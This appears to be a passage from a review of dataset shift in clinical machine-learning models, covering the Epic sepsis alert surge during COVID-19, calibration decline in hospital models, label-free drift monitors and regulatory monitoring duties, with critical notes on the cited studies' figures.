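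### Shifts in live systems

The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial product built into many hospitals' record systems. It scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the model's alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were far too many.

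Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They used an alert threshold of 6 and allowed at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
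| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed many of the healthier patients, but the number of alerts also rose by 43% from 953. If only patients without alerts had left, that number would have stayed the same, and the share of patients with an alert would have risen from 9% to 14% by the third week. Either the patients in hospital were sicker than before or the model was scoring them wrongly. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy.

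The published accounts do not establish which type of shift occurred. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and attribute them to changes in patients' demographics, which would be a covariate shift. They also write that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* leaves open whether patients were sicker, the model was less accurate, or both. These accounts are not independent, because Karandeep Singh, who led the hospital's clinical AI committee, co-wrote both papers and is the expert quoted in the university's article.

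Michigan could pause the alerts without knowing whether they were right, because the nurses' workload was a problem either way. The pause relieved the nurses but also removed any correct warnings, and none of the accounts gives their number. The loss may have been small, since outside evaluations cited in Kopanitsa (2026), *Validation is not enough*, found the model poor at ranking patients by risk and poorly calibrated in routine use.

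Diagnosing the shift might not have given the hospital many more options. Davis and colleagues note that licences for commercial models can forbid hospitals from recalibrating or retraining them. A hospital under such a licence can change the alert threshold, switch the model off or wait for the vendor to update it.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, by contrast, knew the cause of a shift because it had made the change itself. Its model predicts which patients will have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide within 30 days. Davis and colleagues tracked how many patients the model flagged for each one who did. The median was 19 in the first year and jumped to 136 in February 2021, when the hospital began to apply the model to a much broader group of patients.

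The figure was still 22 among the original group, so the model's performance had hardly changed for the patients it was designed for. An engineer who looked only at the overall figure could have concluded from the jump that the model was failing. Davis and colleagues suggest that 136 may still be acceptable, depending on what follow-up costs, and that the hospital should look at particular clinics and groups. Knowing what had changed moved the question from how to repair the model to where to use it.

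The results for a second Vanderbilt model, which predicts whether patients will be readmitted within 30 days, were harder to interpret. In the last year of the study, fewer patients may have been readmitted than the model predicted. Either better care or a model that had become miscalibrated would produce that pattern.

Outside medicine, Instacart's response to the stockpiling of March 2020 is unusual because the company published a performance figure from before the shift, during it and after retraining. It reported no comparison with the old model, so some of the recovery may have come from the end of panic buying. Finlayson and colleagues mention a less successful case, Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from web searches and failed to capture the swine flu epidemic.

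### Slow decline in models left alone

Kopanitsa describes a decline that took months. The study covers four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation, each followed for 18 to 24 months after it went into service. Kopanitsa analysed the systems' live predictions retrospectively.

The table gives each system's AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, and its calibration slope. The slope is 1 when the predicted risks have the right spread, and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low predictions are too low.

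| System | AUROC at validation | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, later | Slope at validation | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk estimated from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

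Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails before the ranking of patients does. This fits the first two systems, where a hospital watching only AUROC would have seen a drop of 0.01 in the first six months. The scan-based system is an exception, because its AUROC fell as early as its calibration.

Changes in the patients explained little of the decline. On a standardised scale, the association between missing inputs and the calibration slope ranged from −0.21 to −0.42 across the four systems, compared with −0.03 to −0.06 for patient demographics. In the two acute-care systems, the inputs that increasingly went missing included recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished notes. In the terms used for the streaming service's failed join, the recorded features X\* had changed more than the patients had.

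A hospital can count missing inputs when the model makes a prediction, but the outcomes arrived between one day and eight weeks later. Missing data could therefore serve as an early warning, although the evidence is limited. Each system had only about two years of monthly figures, and two quantities that both worsen over time will be associated even if neither affects the other.

Kopanitsa studied only systems whose owners had not retrained them or changed their thresholds, in order to observe models that stayed the same. This excluded any system whose staff had noticed a decline and corrected it, so the study can't show how often hospitals make such corrections.

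### Replaying the pandemic on stored records

Researchers have also tested monitors retrospectively on data from the pandemic. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, replayed 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group near Toronto. A model checked each image for 14 findings. Its average AUROC stayed stable when COVID-19 arrived, but a monitor that used the images and the model's outputs together, without labels, detected the arrival and, later, the end of the first wave.

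Both alarms came late. The monitor compared two sets of 500 images, each drawn from a period of at least 30 days, with a 30-day gap between the periods. Images of a new disease would therefore have taken time to accumulate in the recent set.

Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift. An operator who is mainly worried about harm could equally conclude that drift is a poor proxy for lost performance. But the stable AUROC does not prove that the shift was harmless, for three reasons:

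- COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the model could not lose marks for failing to recognise it.
- The AUROC was an average over all the findings. In simulated shifts, scores for single findings moved more than the averages, which changed by less than 3%.
- Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and a new disease may change how radiologists write them.

The simulated shifts also show how much data such a monitor needs. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a shift towards patients aged 18 to 35 when they replaced 5% of the recent sample, and one towards patients aged 65 or over only when they replaced 30%. It detected a rise in the share of men only when the added men made up 40% of the sample. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even at 50%. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

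Even a hospital that gets labels can benefit from a drift alarm, because the alarm may show that its labelled sample is out of date. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month, to match its patients, and finds seven false alerts among the men and two among the women. That is a rate of 9%. If nine in ten patients were now women, the same monthly check would still give 9%, but the true rate would be about 19%. (The percentages printed in the paper, 9.8% and 23%, don't match its counts.)

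The pandemic did not disrupt every clinical model. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports on models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury that were trained on earlier records from two German hospitals and tested on records up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly from year to year, and alerts did not surge. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to change how useful the models would have been for clinical decisions.

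These results are hard to compare with Michigan's. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues compared whole years, which could hide the effect of a surge that lasted a few weeks. Their models also used different data, including clinical notes, and most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, the health-software company that made the models. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a major world event must make a model perform worse.

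The length of the period compared mattered in Toronto too. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals to study a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. Their label-free monitor compared the model's outputs using maximum mean discrepancy. It detected no shift when they treated the pandemic as a single period, but it detected one in April 2020 when they examined 14 days at a time.

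The monitor also responded to some changes in medical practice. When one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP (used for heart failure) and D-dimer (used for blood clots), the monitor reported shifts, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. When two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, the monitor reported no shift. Subasri and colleagues knew about these changes beforehand and chose the periods to match them, so they tested whether the monitor would respond to a known cause. A hospital that received the same alarm would have to find the cause itself.

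### Did updating the models help?

Unlike the other replay studies, Subasri and colleagues also tested remedies. To transfer a model between hospitals, they trained it on several and then fine-tuned it on the one where it would be used. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 on average, at both academic and community hospitals. Training only on community hospitals raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals, but the difference between the two gains is within the margin of error.

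Adding training data did not always help. A model fine-tuned on more and more data from community hospitals got steadily worse at academic ones. At one hospital, the best model was trained without data from one particular other hospital. Choosing the training data well therefore required knowing which hospitals differed, but not whether the difference was a covariate shift or a concept shift.

They ran the monitor every day from March 2019 to August 2020 and updated the model on recent patients whenever it detected a shift. They report that this worked better than updating at fixed intervals, whereas fixed intervals worked better in Dasari's simulations of abrupt and gradual drift. The monitor needed no labels, but updating the model required labels showing which recent patients had died.

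The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper reports that, during the pandemic, updating the model raised its AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it alone. This figure is almost certainly an error, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1. The unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to random guessing, yet its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the disease groups the paper describes. The researchers also appear to have tuned the alarm threshold and other settings on the same 18 months of data they used to measure the benefit, which tends to exaggerate it.

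The effect of a shift on a model's errors is clearer when more time passes between training and use. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Compared with its results in the earlier period, for every 100 patients the model missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and wrongly flagged seven more of the 89 who did not. A method that also adapted to 1,500 unlabelled recent patients missed about as many cases as ordinary training on data up to 2016.

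### Running the monitor

A monitor can also fail for reasons unrelated to its statistics. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring platform that researchers installed at two NHS trusts in Britain. The platform is federated, meaning each trust keeps its patients' data and shares only summary results. To simulate live use, the researchers ran 898 stored chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other through two commercial AI products.

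The platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers tried to collect the second trust's data too late, so they could report on changes in the images and in the AI products' outputs at only one trust. A hospital that began investigating an incident two months after it happened would also have found the raw data deleted.

At the remaining trust, the platform flagged 78 of the 898 images as unusual. Most had real quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient, so the flags could help staff decide which images to retake. But this count is not evidence of drift, because the researchers had set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images' scores. With a threshold set this way, the method would flag a little under 10% of any collection.

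Cumulative-sum charts tracked how often each product reported each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex. The charts signalled four changes, including a rise in reports of masses in the centre of the chest. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts, so some of the four signals may be false alarms.

The platform also recorded how often readers accepted the AI's results. At one trust, the rate did not change over ten sessions, but at the other, the fitted rate rose from about 70% to 83%. No single reader's record crossed the alarm limit. The readers may have become too trusting, or they may have learned when the product was right, but the study had no correct answers to check their decisions against.

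Luis and colleagues conclude that this kind of monitoring is feasible. Their study supports this for the software, which displayed results about 20 seconds after receiving an image, but the study did not test any response to an alarm. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

### What regulators ask for

The EU's Medical Device Regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for surveillance of a device after it reaches the market. Koch and colleagues consider this helpful, because detecting a shift requires technical knowledge of the product that an outside auditor might lack. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime.

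According to Dolin and colleagues, US Food and Drug Administration guidelines on medical software emphasise ongoing evaluation, including statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also treats monitoring as essential.

These duties and recommendations mainly concern whether a system still performs acceptably, which is closer to detecting harm than to detecting a shift or identifying its type. Kopanitsa finds that existing frameworks give little guidance on how to detect a decline in performance when labels are late or incomplete, or when the model has influenced the labels. For example, a sepsis alert that leads to early treatment may prevent the outcome that would have confirmed the alert.

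Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to set up committees that oversee AI, and clinicians to report model predictions that conflict with their own judgement. Their checklist matches remedies to causes. If a disease has become more or less common, the hospital should recalibrate the model. If its records use new codes that nobody can map to the old ones, it should retrain the model. For a new disease, they say only that the response depends on the specific cause.

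Even if the manufacturer is responsible, it lacks some of the necessary knowledge. It knows how the model works, but at Michigan the nurses noticed the problem. A hospital can also trace missing vital signs and late laboratory results more easily than the manufacturer can. Kopanitsa therefore argues that developers, clinical managers and hospital IT departments should share responsibility, and that each kind of alarm should have a planned response.

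Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should routinely use statistical tests with known error rates and stated assumptions instead of occasional manual checks. In their framework, the operator first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, the operator tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, then looks for the patients most affected.

This order would have suited Kore and colleagues' X-rays, where an alarm about the images would have prompted a check of the model's accuracy. However, the later test runs only if the initial test detects a shift, so if the initial test detects 80% of harmful shifts, the whole procedure can detect at most 80%.

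The stated assumptions can also fail in a hospital. Dolin and colleagues assume that cases within each period are independent, which isn't true of patients in the same outbreak. A guarantee for a single test also would not cover a monitor like the one from Subasri and colleagues, which tested overlapping 14-day windows every day.

At Michigan, a valid test on the model's scores would have confirmed what the nurses had already noticed. To find out whether the alerts were wrong, the hospital would have needed confirmed diagnoses for a sample of patients, some with alerts and some without.
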